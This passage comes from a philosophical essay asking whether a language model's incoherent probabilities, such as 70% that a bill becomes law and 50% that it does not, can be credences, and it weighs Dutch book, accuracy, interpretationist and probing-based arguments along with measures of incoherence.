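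Aaron Bronfman concluded from cases like this that someone with incoherent credences might reasonably keep them. Joyce answers that the problem disappears if a single measure is correct in each context, and that knowing one's credences are sure to be beaten is bad enough, even without knowing which credences beat them. The second answer is more useful here. Bronfman's objection makes it harder to say how the model should revise its 70% and 50%, but it gives no reason to think those numbers were fine.

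### When more accurate credences fit the evidence worse

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of exactly 70% that the bill will become law. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates 70% that it will and 50% that it won't gives the bill less than 70%, and every coherent one gives it less than 61%, so adopting any of them would mean disregarding the evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this objection in 2012 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair that dominates theirs assigns something other than 0.7 to heads. If fitting the evidence matters in its own right, it may not be irrational to have dominated credences when all the credences that dominate them fit the evidence poorly.

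A natural reply is that this person is already ignoring some of the evidence, because a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit the evidence better, although they do not dominate 0.7 and 0.6. So the person's credences do seem faulty, but the evidence about tails may explain the fault better than the guaranteed loss of accuracy does. This weakens the accuracy argument as an account of *why* incoherence is a fault, but does little to defend incoherence.

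Dominance reasoning also assumes that having certain credences does not change the facts they are about. The encyclopedia describes a mind-reader who makes a claim true if your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, and otherwise makes false whichever of the two you favour. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate 0.8 and 0.1, because they are more accurate whether the claim is true or false. Yet adopting them would make you much less accurate, because the mind-reader would then make the claim false. The exception is narrow, though a mild version of it might apply to a model whose forecasts lawmakers read.

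### Faulty credences are still credences

One can calculate a Brier score for any two numbers, even if they come from two people who disagree. A poor score counts against a believer only if the numbers are that believer's own estimates of what is true. Joyce assumes that all of a person's credences, "coherent or not", are their best estimates of the truth values of claims. Like the Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument therefore supports the normative claim but presupposes that incoherent credences exist.

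Someone defending the constitutive claim might instead begin with the nature of belief. Hofweber and colleagues follow a long tradition in holding that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and that this is part of what makes a state a belief. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas merely imagining it is not defective just because it is false. So perhaps being subject to a standard of truth is also part of what makes a state a credence, and since accuracy requires coherence, perhaps coherence is too.

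The second step does not follow, because a state can be subject to a standard without meeting it. False beliefs, for example, fail the standard of truth but are still beliefs. It would be odd if a guaranteed shortfall of 0.02 stopped a set of credences from being credences, when being confidently wrong reduces accuracy far more and does not. Coherent credences of 10% and 90% would have an inaccuracy score of 1.62 if the bill became law, compared with 0.34 for the incoherent 70/50 pair.

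Those numbers also make it hard to use coherence to test whether a state should be judged by its accuracy. Hess and Levine suggest that if estimates read from a model's internal activity are close to coherent, one might say that the model "has beliefs" about the claims. If the estimates are far from coherent, they think the model may lack such beliefs, or the probes may have missed them. This could be a sensible way to search for beliefs, but the dominance theorem gives no reason to conclude that the model lacks beliefs rather than that the probes missed them.

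### Truth or training data

The accuracy argument applies to a language model only if truth is the standard for its internal states. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this depends on the model's training. A pre-trained model has learned only to predict how text continues, and its internal states are good only insofar as they help it do so. Such a model might represent the world in order to predict text, but if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, the falsehood would not be a defect. They conclude that pre-trained models generally have no beliefs and are "arational", like a toaster, and that norms of coherence do not apply to them.

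Suppose that in the training text, 70% of the replies to "Will the bill become law?" are "yes", and so are 50% of the replies to "Will the bill fail to become law?" These are different replies, often by different people, so a "yes" to one question does not exclude a "yes" to the other. All four combinations are possible, so the corners are those of a full square, and every pair of probabilities is coherent as a forecast of the text. That includes 70/50, which is incoherent as a pair of credences about the bill. No other pair dominates 70/50 as a forecast, and a model that switched to 60/40 would predict the replies worse.

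If pre-trained models have no credences, incoherence is not the reason, because a pre-trained model that happened to give coherent probabilities, such as 70% to a claim and 30% to its negation, would also lack them.

Experiments with artificial text also suggest that a model's states can become coherent without having truth as their standard. Betz and Richardson, in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained models on texts by simulated authors whose beliefs were known. They found that the models aggregated the individual authors' judgments, and they offer this as an explanation of why language models are incoherent. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* reports that models gradually became probabilistically coherent when trained further on texts they had generated. A model's own texts give it no new information about the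 world, so it is hard to see how this training could have given its states truth as their standard.

The argument that pre-trained models lack beliefs may, however, also imply that humans lack them. Natural selection favoured human brains because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would have favoured a false picture of the world if that had helped more. Few people conclude that human beliefs should be judged by whether they aid reproduction rather than by whether they are true. If truth can be the standard for human beliefs even though it was only a means to survival and reproduction, perhaps it can be the standard for a pre-trained model's picture of the world too. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why the two cases differ. They might point out that perception constantly corrects human beliefs, and they do count a connection to the world through a camera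 as one way for a model to acquire beliefs.

The more common way is further training, in which developers usually have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that when the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a standard and so become beliefs, and that the accuracy argument then applies to them as it does to human credences. They think that training a model on text chosen because it is true might have the same effect, but not training it on text that merely happens to be true. They acknowledge a gap in their argument about ratings, since raters can only reward what they *believe* to be true. This does not seem fatal, because teachers have the same limitation and their pupils still acquire beliefs.

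A bigger difficulty is that training can reward true answers without rewarding accurate credences. In the simplest scheme, a model answers "yes" or "no" and earns one point if it is right. If it says "yes" with probability 0.7, its average score falls short of one point by 0.3 when the claim is true and by 0.7 when it is false. This shortfall is the absolute error, the measure under which 70/50 and 60/40 tie. Such training would give the model no incentive to make the two probabilities add up to 1, except by pushing it towards certainty. Under Hofweber and colleagues' own definition, these "yes" and "no" probabilities are the model's credences. Training that applied the Brier score to stated probabilities would instead reward the kind of accuracy that the theorem is about.

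Hofweber and colleagues could reply that ratings only make truth the standard, and that philosophy then determines how to measure closeness to truth. This is reasonable, but it weakens the link between a state's standard and the model's training, and their case against beliefs in pre-trained models relies on that link.

Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model tuned for truthfulness may still be under the norm to match its original training text, which is full of contradictions. Its 70% and 50% might then fail by the standard of truth but succeed in matching the text. To separate these two standards, they propose pre-training models on text whose degree of coherence is known. They report that in related experiments the models' probabilities tracked how incoherent the training text was, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective in models. But we would expect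 the same result if the probabilities were subject only to the norm of matching the data.

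## Whether coherence is part of what a credence is

The betting and accuracy arguments are both criticisms of credences that someone already has. Showing that incoherent numbers cannot express credences requires an account of what credences *are* that rules out incoherent ones, or at least very incoherent ones. Decision theorists and philosophers of mind have offered such accounts, most of which start from the question of how an observer could work out what someone believes.

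### Credences as a summary of choices

Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs through preferences grew into a view of what credences are. Representation theorems, like the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, apply to people whose preferences obey certain rules, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The theorems show that anyone like this can be described as having coherent probabilities and a set of utilities, and as always preferring the option with the higher expected utility, which is its average utility weighted by the probabilities. Only one set of probabilities fits in a description of this kind. On the resulting view, to have credences is to be describable in this way, and a person's credences are the probabilities in the description.

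Taken strictly, this view makes incoherent credences impossible, because the theorems supply only coherent probabilities. It is also very harsh, because the theorems apply to all of someone's preferences together. A model that actually bought and sold bets at 0.70 and 0.50 would break the rules for preferences, and so would have no credences about anything, including whether Paris is in France. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, quotes a milder version from Maher, who counts an attribution of credences and utilities as correct if it makes sufficiently good sense of someone's preferences, and better sense than any rival. On this version, someone with a few stray preferences can still have credences. But if the only candidate attributions are coherent, the correct one is coherent too, and the model might count as having credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and acting on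 them imperfectly.

Davidson offered a deeper reason for the constitutive claim in "Mental Events" (1970), where he compared attributing attitudes to assigning lengths. We can give rods lengths in metres only because rods behave in a regular way. If a 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end did not reach as far as a 5-metre rod, it would be unclear what "2 metres" meant. The same worry arises for "50%". Ramsey defined believing a claim to degree one half as not caring whether a prize depends on the claim being true or on its being false. By that definition, anyone with a credence of 0.5 that the bill will fail also has a credence of 0.5 that it will pass. Nobody could have a credence of 0.5 that it will fail and 0.7 that it will pass, because the indifference that makes the 0.5 correct rules out the 0.7.

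This may be the best argument for requiring full coherence, since it concerns what the numbers mean and does not depend on losses or errors. But there are other ways to give "50%" a meaning. For example, a credence could count as 0.5 if someone is as confident of the claim as they are that a fair coin will land heads, and as 0.7 if they are as confident of it as they are of drawing a red ball from an urn where seven of the ten balls are red. Someone could then be as confident that the bill will pass as they are of drawing the red ball, and as confident that it will fail as they are of heads, which gives credences that add up to 1.2. Their credences about coins and urns do have to be coherent, or the comparison would be useless, but their credences about the bill don't.

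### Other scales and other effects of belief

The view that credences summarise choices also depends on how one turns choices into numbers. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit coherent credences also fit incoherent ones, unless one assumes that people maximise expected utility. Suppose someone's choices fit credences of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.4 that it will fail. We can square both numbers to get 0.36 and 0.16, and describe the person as weighting each utility by the square root of the credence. The new description predicts the same choices, but its credences add up to only 0.52. So preferences alone cannot show that credences are coherent. Zynda thought that we could still choose the coherent description on practical grounds, but that this meant giving up a fully realist view of credences.

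The two descriptions may not actually disagree. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses whether such alternatives are different psychological models or only variants in notation, as 20 °C and 68 °F are. If they are variants, a weaker constitutive claim survives, namely that credences must be coherent on some fixed scale. The 70/50 pair might pass this test if the model writes "70%" for what others call 60% and "50%" for what others call 40%. But the model would have to use the same scale everywhere. Any scale that makes the pair coherent assigns a figure above 50% and below 70% to something exactly as likely as not, so a model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is not using such a scale.

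Christensen objects that credences do much more than guide choices. For example, a friend is sad because she has little confidence that she will get a job. A man in a film grows more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. Patients who are confident that they are taking effective medicine tend to improve, and nobody would explain this by a disposition to choose whatever maximises utility. If being confident that there is an intruder were just a disposition to prefer certain bets, it would be a mystery why it goes along with fear.

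These effects can point to different credences. Someone might bet as though the chance of an intruder were 5% but lie awake as though it were 50%. Christensen argues that when the effects conflict, the best overall interpretation of a person may not be the one on which their preferences maximise expected utility. So even people whose preferences obey every rule may have incoherent credences. He also defends the idea of believers without preferences. He asks us to imagine caring less and less about more and more things, and finds no temptation to say that all our beliefs would disappear along with the last preference. One could object that such a person would still be disposed to form the usual preferences if they started to care again. Christensen replies that they may be unable to care again, or that whatever made them care might also destroy their beliefs.

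Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek used a similar example in 2007, a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. They examined several attempts to define degrees of belief through bets or preferences, judged that all of them fail, and proposed to treat "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, understood through its role in a theory of rational belief and decision rather than defined in other terms. No definition then rules out credences of 0.7 and 0.5. However, this proposal is less helpful for language models than for monks. We readily grant the monk credences because she is like us in most other respects. It is unclear whether a model has any credences at all, and calling the concept primitive does not show what evidence to look for.

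### Interpretationism

Interpretationists can accept much of this criticism and still defend a constitutive claim. They hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour, which can include conversation and signs of fear as well as bets.

Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what they believe at the same time, and can only start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that the interpreter would begin with obvious questions, such as whether it is raining, and leave the speaker's views on monetary policy for later.

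In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The answer should present Karl as a rational agent, and Lewis hoped to spell out this rationality in terms of expected utility. It should also include the mistakes we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. For Daniel Dennett, a system is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the "intentional stance" towards it. This means working out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

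Coherence matters here because what a belief is about depends partly on its connections with other beliefs. Suppose the model with the 70/50 pair also gives 80% to the bill becoming law this week, 10% to it doing so this month, and 90% to Parliament being dissolved before any vote. After enough answers like these, we would stop thinking that the model has strange opinions about the bill and start to doubt that its numbers are about the bill at all. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Davidson and Lewis both treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs, and that Davidson thought isolated "beliefs" that fail to cohere with one another would not really be beliefs.

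None of this requires every belief to fit with every other. In "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), Dennett describes a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. Because we see him as mostly rational, we expect him to be embarrassed and hand over two more cents when someone points out the mistake. But it is hard to say which false belief he had when he counted out the change, since he presumably does not think that 25 minus 12 is 11. If the model's pair is a slip of this kind, the model might have many credences but no exact one about the bill.

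Lewis described a more stable kind of incoherence in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs had been divided into separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. A model that reliably outputs 70% when the question is positive and 50% when it is negative resembles Lewis more than it resembles the lemonade seller. An interpreter could credit it with two fragments, each coherent. This works if only a few topics are affected, but if every change of wording brought out a new fragment, there would be little point in talking about what the *model* believes.

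### Why full coherence asks too much

Anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth is incoherent, however complicated that truth is. Checking by brute force whether a formula with 40 basic propositions is a logical truth can mean going through more than a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations of true and false. Everyone is unsure of some logical truth of this kind, so if credences had to be fully coherent, nobody would have any.

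In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard, on which you should give a logical truth a credence of 1 only when you know it is a logical truth. He was revising the norm, but a defender of the constitutive claim could use the idea to require that credences respect only the logical relations the believer has recognised. The trillion combinations would then not disqualify human credences, but the 70/50 pair would still fail, because anyone who understands "not" knows that a bill cannot both become law and not become law.

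The earlier objection that a norm must be possible to violate also counts against requiring full coherence. A defender can reply that the norm applies to preferences, which ought to obey the rules, and that anyone whose preferences break them has no credences. This reply preserves a norm, but it has the strange consequence that someone with prices of 0.70 and 0.50 would have no opinions to correct, and would acquire a complete set by changing one price.

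Davidson has a better reply in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982). Calling a belief irrational presupposes having identified it correctly, which an interpreter can do only against a background of attitudes that mostly make sense. An interpreter who attributes incoherence too freely loses that background, and with it the grounds for calling anything irrational. Similarly, "acommodate" is a misspelling of "accommodate", but "xqzt" is not, because too little of the word is left. So people can violate the norm of coherence in some places as long as they comply with it in most others.

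This answers the objection, since a requirement to be *mostly* coherent allows credences that are not fully coherent. But it gives up the idea that one incoherent pair is enough for disqualification. It is also debatable whether the background has to be probabilistically coherent. Suppose someone's credences in an uncertain claim and its negation always add up to 120%, but they lower their credence in a claim when evidence comes in against it, and they are never more confident of a claim than of something it entails. An interpreter would have little trouble understanding this person, even though nearly every pair of their credences is incoherent.

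The dispute therefore involves three theses, which have different consequences for the model.

| Thesis | Who holds it | The model with the 70/50 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Credences must be fully coherent | Those who equate credences with the probabilities in a representation theorem and apply the view strictly | It has no credences if it would act on both numbers. If it would not, it may have coherent credences that the numbers misreport. |
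| Credences must be approximately coherent | Davidson, Lewis and Dennett, and in a graded form Herrmann and Levinstein | It can have credences if most of its other attitudes fit together, though perhaps no exact credence about the bill. |
| Credences need not be coherent | Eriksson and Hájek, Hofweber and colleagues and, with a reservation, Christensen | It may have credences of 0.7 and 0.5, if something other than coherence makes them credences. |

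Christensen allows, however, that beliefs may consist in their effects on behaviour and on other mental states. If those effects include drawing the obvious inferences, a believer might need some coherence.

Anyone who holds that credences need not be coherent must explain what makes 0.7 a credence and not just a number. Hofweber and colleagues give part of an answer when they say that the closer a credence is to 1, the harder the belief is to give up when it meets new evidence or conflicts with other beliefs. One could test whether this is true of a model. If bad news lowered its 70% for the bill as easily as its 55% for a similar bill, there would be little reason to treat the difference between the two numbers as a difference in strength of belief. A model could pass this test for each claim separately and still have credences that add up to 120%.

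### Arational or irrational?

Hofweber and colleagues contrast *arational* systems like the toaster, to which the norms of rationality do not apply, with *irrational* ones, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, who is subject to the norms but does not live up to them. (They set aside a looser use of "rational", on which any intelligent system counts as rational if it works properly.)

A model could be incoherent whether it was arational or irrational, so the disqualifying argument can't treat incoherence as a sign that the model is arational. A toaster with a faulty display might flash "70%" and "50%", and a confused voter might sincerely give the same answers. We need other evidence to tell them apart. Hofweber and colleagues look for it in the model's training, so they would call the 70/50 pair irrational only in a model whose states have truth as their standard.

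Their assent formula cannot settle the matter, because it produces a number for any model, including those they think have no beliefs. They say it captures strength of belief only "assuming we can talk about belief in the model at all", so not every number it produces is a credence.

They also suggest that coherence is a reasonable demand on people but not on a purely pre-trained model, because people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while the model learns from text, which contains many. One might object that most of what people know about bills also comes from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues reply that even when our evidence conflicts, what it points to is coherent. But most of a model's training text is about the same coherent world, so the difference must lie in the standard that training gives the model's states, not in the text.

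Davidson would probably object at an earlier stage. Hofweber and colleagues assume without argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and then ask whether these states are beliefs. On Davidson's view, no state would be about the bill unless it fitted together with enough others, so a model would need some coherence before we could ask whether it is arational or irrational. The real disagreement seems to be about this requirement. Hofweber and colleagues' claim that the negation rule is at best a norm does not address it, since a model could occasionally break that rule and still have the background coherence that Davidson requires.

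### Four standards for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein take a more practical approach, proposing standards that a representation inside a language model should meet before researchers call it belief-like. They look inside the model partly because, when they wrote in 2024, models did little except produce text, did not plan far ahead and could not collect the winnings from a bet. That reason is weaker now that models work as agents on long software projects, which gives an interpreter far more behaviour to study. But the approach remains attractive because researchers can read and edit a model's internal activity in ways that they cannot with a person's brain.

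Their first standard is accuracy. The beliefs that researchers read from the representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know, and credences should do well on a strictly proper score. They reason that true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy is not enough, because researchers can only test it on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that classified sentences as true or false with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

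Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test for use by altering the model's activity so that a true sentence registers as false, then checking whether its answer to "true or false?" gets worse.

Under the remaining standard, coherence, the representation should obey the probability axioms. It should also be "rich", meaning that a method that reads the model's credence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" also works for the two joined by "and". Finally, it should give the same result for different sentences with the same meaning. This last requirement goes beyond the axioms. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, but no rule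 about "not", "and" and "or" connects them.

The standard is lenient, however, about how much coherence is required. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect models to be perfectly coherent, and note that people aren't either. They say that a more coherent representation is more belief-like, other things being equal, and they set no minimum. They do compare their requirement with Davidson's and Lewis's, and hold that without *some* coherence we cannot make sense of a model as representing truth. But they conclude only that it would probably not be very useful to describe a model that fails all four standards as having beliefs, which is weaker than saying that the model has none.

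Their reasons for requiring coherence differ in how far they support the claim that coherence is part of what a credence is. One is that a method of measurement should not give different results for "Paris is in France and Proust was French" and the same sentence with its halves swapped. That is desirable, but a failure might only mean that the probe is bad. Another is that rational degrees of belief are coherent, and a representation that explains a model's success should be at least roughly like them. This is a reason to expect coherence in a successful model, but a less successful one could still have incoherent credences. The reason closest to interpretationism is that coherence lets us see the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. If its credences changed with every rewording, we would not know what it really believed.

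These standards apply to what goes on inside the model, so written answers of 70% and 50% do not directly violate them. But suppose a probe also read 0.7 and 0.5 from the model's internal activity. A total 0.2 above 1 for one uncertain bill would be a poor reason to deny that the representation was belief-like if it was also accurate about thousands of settled facts, worked across unrelated topics, and changed the model's forecasts when researchers edited it. Incoherence about settled facts would be a stronger reason. If the probe read 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Paris is not in France", and found similar pairs for other familiar facts, the representation could hardly explain how the model gets such questions right, and there would be little reason to call it a belief.

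## Degrees of incoherence

If credences need only be approximately coherent, as Davidson, Lewis and Dennett held, a defender of the disqualifying argument must say how much incoherence is too much. The probability axioms don't set a threshold, because a set of numbers either satisfies them or doesn't. Yet 70% for the bill passing and 31% for it failing seem nearly coherent, while 70% and 69% do not. Some researchers measure this difference by how much an opponent could win by betting against the probabilities, and others by how far the probabilities are from the nearest coherent set.

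### Guaranteed loss and the size of the bets

The model with the 70/50 pair loses 0.20 on two bets that pay 1 each. If the bets paid 1,000 each, it would lose 200 with the same probabilities. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets, and assume that the opponent picks the bets that maximize this ratio.

There are several ways to measure the size of a set of bets. The stakes on the bill add up to 2, which gives a score of 0.10. Counting only the largest stake gives a size of 1 and a score of 0.20. Another measure is the deposit one side would need to cover its possible losses on all the bets, added together. The model could lose 0.70 on one bet and 0.50 on the other, so its deposit is 1.20 and the score is about 0.17. The opponent's deposit is 0.80, which gives a score of 0.25.

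Deposits have the clearest practical meaning but lead to strange scores. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in a contradiction would pay 0.001 for a bet that cannot win, and lose the whole deposit. That gives a score of 1, the same as for a credence of 0.5. Dividing the loss by the stakes instead gives much more sensible scores of 0.001 and 0.5. Schervish and colleagues find that the measures based on stakes have better mathematical properties on balance.

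Arbitrage profit, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar apply to language models, divides by the sum of the stakes. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j (one of the finest outcomes that the events distinguish) and 0 if it does not. The opponent chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, which is negative for a bet against it. Then

arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

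The sum is the opponent's net gain in one atom. The minimum over atoms is the opponent's worst-case gain from a given set of bets, and the maximum over bets is the largest gain the opponent can guarantee.

For the bill, the opponent sells half a unit of each bet, takes in 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whatever happens, for an arbitrage profit of 0.10. The stock forecasts are 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two narrow ranges and 0.8167 for the wide range they make up. These forecasts guarantee a loss of 0.0334 on three bets that pay 1 each, so the arbitrage profit is a third of that, or about 0.0111.

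### Profit as distance

Arbitrage profit can also be understood without bets, as the smallest d such that the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most d. The 70/50 pair becomes coherent at 60/40, which changes each number by 0.10, and any other coherent pair would change at least one number by more. The stock forecasts become coherent if the probabilities of both narrow ranges rise by 0.0111 and that of the wide range falls by 0.0111.

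The profit cannot exceed d because a guaranteed gain cannot be more than the average gain. At coherent prices, any set of bets has an average net gain of 0, so if each actual price is within d of a coherent one, stakes totalling 1 can gain at most d on average.

We can show that the opponent can reach d by imagining a game in which the opponent chooses the bets and a second player chooses a coherent set of probabilities for calculating the average gain. If the second player goes first, the opponent does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its coherent probability. The second player therefore chooses the coherent set that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is d. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, implies that the opponent does equally well going first. The opponent can therefore choose bets that gain at least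 d on average under *every* coherent set. For each atom, one of these sets gives it probability 1, so the bets gain at least d in every atom.

If the limit of 1 applies to each stake separately instead of to their total, the same reasoning gives the smallest *total* adjustment, which is 0.20 for the bill. Hess and Levine instead measure distance by adding up a penalty for each number, and show that for a broad class of penalties there is exactly one nearest coherent set. The penalty can be the squared change or can come from the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. On the logarithmic version, 99% and 3% for a claim and its negation are more than ten times as incoherent as 51% and 51%, though both pairs total 102% and have an arbitrage profit of 0.01.

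Different measures of incoherence can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a second model gives each of three parties a 42% chance of winning an election that exactly one of them will win.

| Measure | 70/50 on the bill | 42/42/42 on the election | More incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit (largest single adjustment) | 0.100 | 0.087 | The bill |
| Loss relative to the largest stake (total adjustment) | 0.200 | 0.260 | The election |
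| Sum of squared adjustments | 0.020 | 0.023 | The election |

### When less incoherence is an improvement

A measure of incoherence is more useful if lower scores bring a benefit we already care about. De Bona and Staffel show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* that, for suitable combinations of measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For example, moving the 70/50 pair halfway to its nearest coherent neighbour gives 65/45, which lowers the Brier score by 0.015 whether or not the bill becomes law and halves the arbitrage profit to 0.05. An imperfect believer can therefore benefit from becoming a little more coherent, even without becoming fully coherent.

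The guarantee applies only to particular ways of reducing incoherence. Changing the credences from 70/50 to 10/90 would remove the incoherence entirely, but would make them much less accurate if the bill passed. De Bona and Staffel note that the claim that more accurate credences are better is compatible with, but not equivalent to, the claim that less incoherent ones are better.

Even the guaranteed route may not be the best one, because it can lead away from the evidence, as it did with the trick coin. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent pair under the Brier score is 0.5 and 0.5. Moving halfway there cuts the arbitrage profit available against him from 0.30 to 0.15. Moving halfway to 0.2 and 0.8, the credences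 that match the known chances, cuts it by the same amount. His expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.545 after the first move and 0.41 after the second.

The first route can also lead Joshua to choose badly. Suppose he can choose between a safer option, which pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a gamble that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The gamble is worth 4.6 on average and the safer option 3.8. Joshua's credence of 0.2 in heads favours the gamble, but once it rises past 1/3 on its way towards 0.5, it favours the safer option. Konek concludes that openness to Dutch books is a sure sign of some defect, but that the degree of openness does not measure how well credences guide action.

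This matters for the constitutive claim because many philosophers think that guiding action is part of what makes a state a credence. By Konek's reasoning, credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.7 in tails, with an arbitrage profit of 0.05, would guide Joshua better than the coherent 0.5 and 0.5. If the incoherent pair would guide him better, it would be odd to say that only the coherent pair were credences.

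### Where to draw the line

If a model had credences only when its arbitrage profit was below some threshold, whether it had them could depend on which questions we asked. A threshold of 0.05 would separate real models, since the averages that Andrews and Sarkar found ranged from about 0.002 to 0.199. But the model with the 70/50 pair would pass if we asked only whether the bill will become law, because a single 70% is coherent, and fail once we also asked about the negation. Adding questions can raise arbitrage profit but never lower it, so coherent answers about other subjects would not help the model pass again.

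Adding a thousand more pairs like 70/50 on unrelated subjects would not make the score any worse either, because only the worst incoherence counts. This fits poorly with interpretationism, which treats widespread incoherence as a problem but tolerates an isolated lapse. Adding up squared distances would distinguish the two cases, with scores of 0.02 for one bad pair and 20.02 for 1,001. But then a model with only tiny errors would fail any fixed threshold if researchers asked it enough questions. An average avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on how many easy questions are included.

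A vague threshold for incoherence may not be a problem in itself, since many useful concepts have vague boundaries. Some men are bald, for example, even though no exact number of hairs marks where baldness starts. But people who disagree about where it starts still agree on what to count. Different measures of incoherence can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a measure has to be chosen before a threshold can be set.

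In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic describes two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias, where B's credences are more incoherent than A's. They toss the coin once, and both update on the result by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, without rescaling their credences to remove the incoherence. If the coin lands heads, B remains more incoherent, but if it lands tails, A becomes more incoherent than B. Babic objects that a judgment about who is more rational should not depend on luck in this way.

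The example suggests that, on a threshold view, a believer who handled the evidence properly might stop having credences because of how a coin landed. It seems wrong that learning the result of a coin toss could leave someone with no opinion about the coin, even if luck can destroy a belief in other ways, such as through a blow to the head. The objection relies on carrying the incoherence through the update, so it doesn't apply to someone who rescales their credences at that point.

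An interpretationist might do better to drop the threshold for incoherence and ask how well an attribution of credences predicts what the model does. If treating the model as 60% confident of the bill predicted its advice, bets and reactions to news, the 70/50 pair would matter little. If no attribution predicted the model's behavior well, a low incoherence score would not make up for that.

### Two proposals for language models

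Hess and Levine suggest that a model "has beliefs" where probe readings are nearly coherent. They base this on a guess that beliefs arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. They would train a probe on each of several layers of the model and apply the probes to many rewordings of related claims. If all the readings nearly fit a single probability distribution, the heuristics mostly agree. They can agree on an uncertain belief, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

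They give no cut-off for total incoherence, and the total grows with the number of probes and rewordings, so a score "close to zero" would mean something different in each experiment. A more serious problem is that training rewards the probes for coherence, so a low score may show only that the training worked. They build on a method from Burns and colleagues that penalises a probe when its readings for a claim and its negation do not sum to 1, and also when both readings are far from 0. A probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would incur no penalty, even though it did not detect truth.

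Hess and Levine's proposal to use more events helps here. The useless probe would give 1 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", which cannot both be true, and a penalty covering both claims would expose it. A low score is therefore more informative when the claims have many logical connections and the probes were not trained on those connections.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, uses Dutch books to define understanding. A model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no opponent who bets on at most k logically related claims at a time can guarantee a profit above ε per unit staked. With k = 2, the opponent can exploit a claim and its negation, or two phrasings of the same claim. With k = 3, the opponent can also exploit conjunctions and chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". The definition limits the number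 of claims because checking full coherence is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems. The model with the 70/50 pair could understand the vocabulary of bills to degree (2, 0.10) but not to degree (2, 0.05).

This definition makes the dependence on questions explicit, because it always refers to a set of claims, rules of inference and phrasings. It does not specify how small ε must be. In one experiment, Dragonevskiy set a threshold of 0.05 in advance for the median score, but only to decide whether models were incoherent enough to justify further research. All four models scored below it. Qwen2.5-7B had an overall median of 0.0001, but its median on pairs of negated or reworded claims comparing mountain heights was 0.428 out of a possible 0.5.

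Dragonevskiy concludes that this model understands "capital of", where its median was zero, but not "higher than". That diagnosis seems wrong. A person who guesses differently when asked twice about two obscure mountains may know exactly what "higher" means but not know the mountains. The definition also cannot support the disqualifying argument as it stands, because it assumes that the model has credences and makes understanding depend on whether an opponent could exploit them. Under this definition, a model that fails the test lacks understanding but still has credences, although they are incoherent.

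### Coherence without credences

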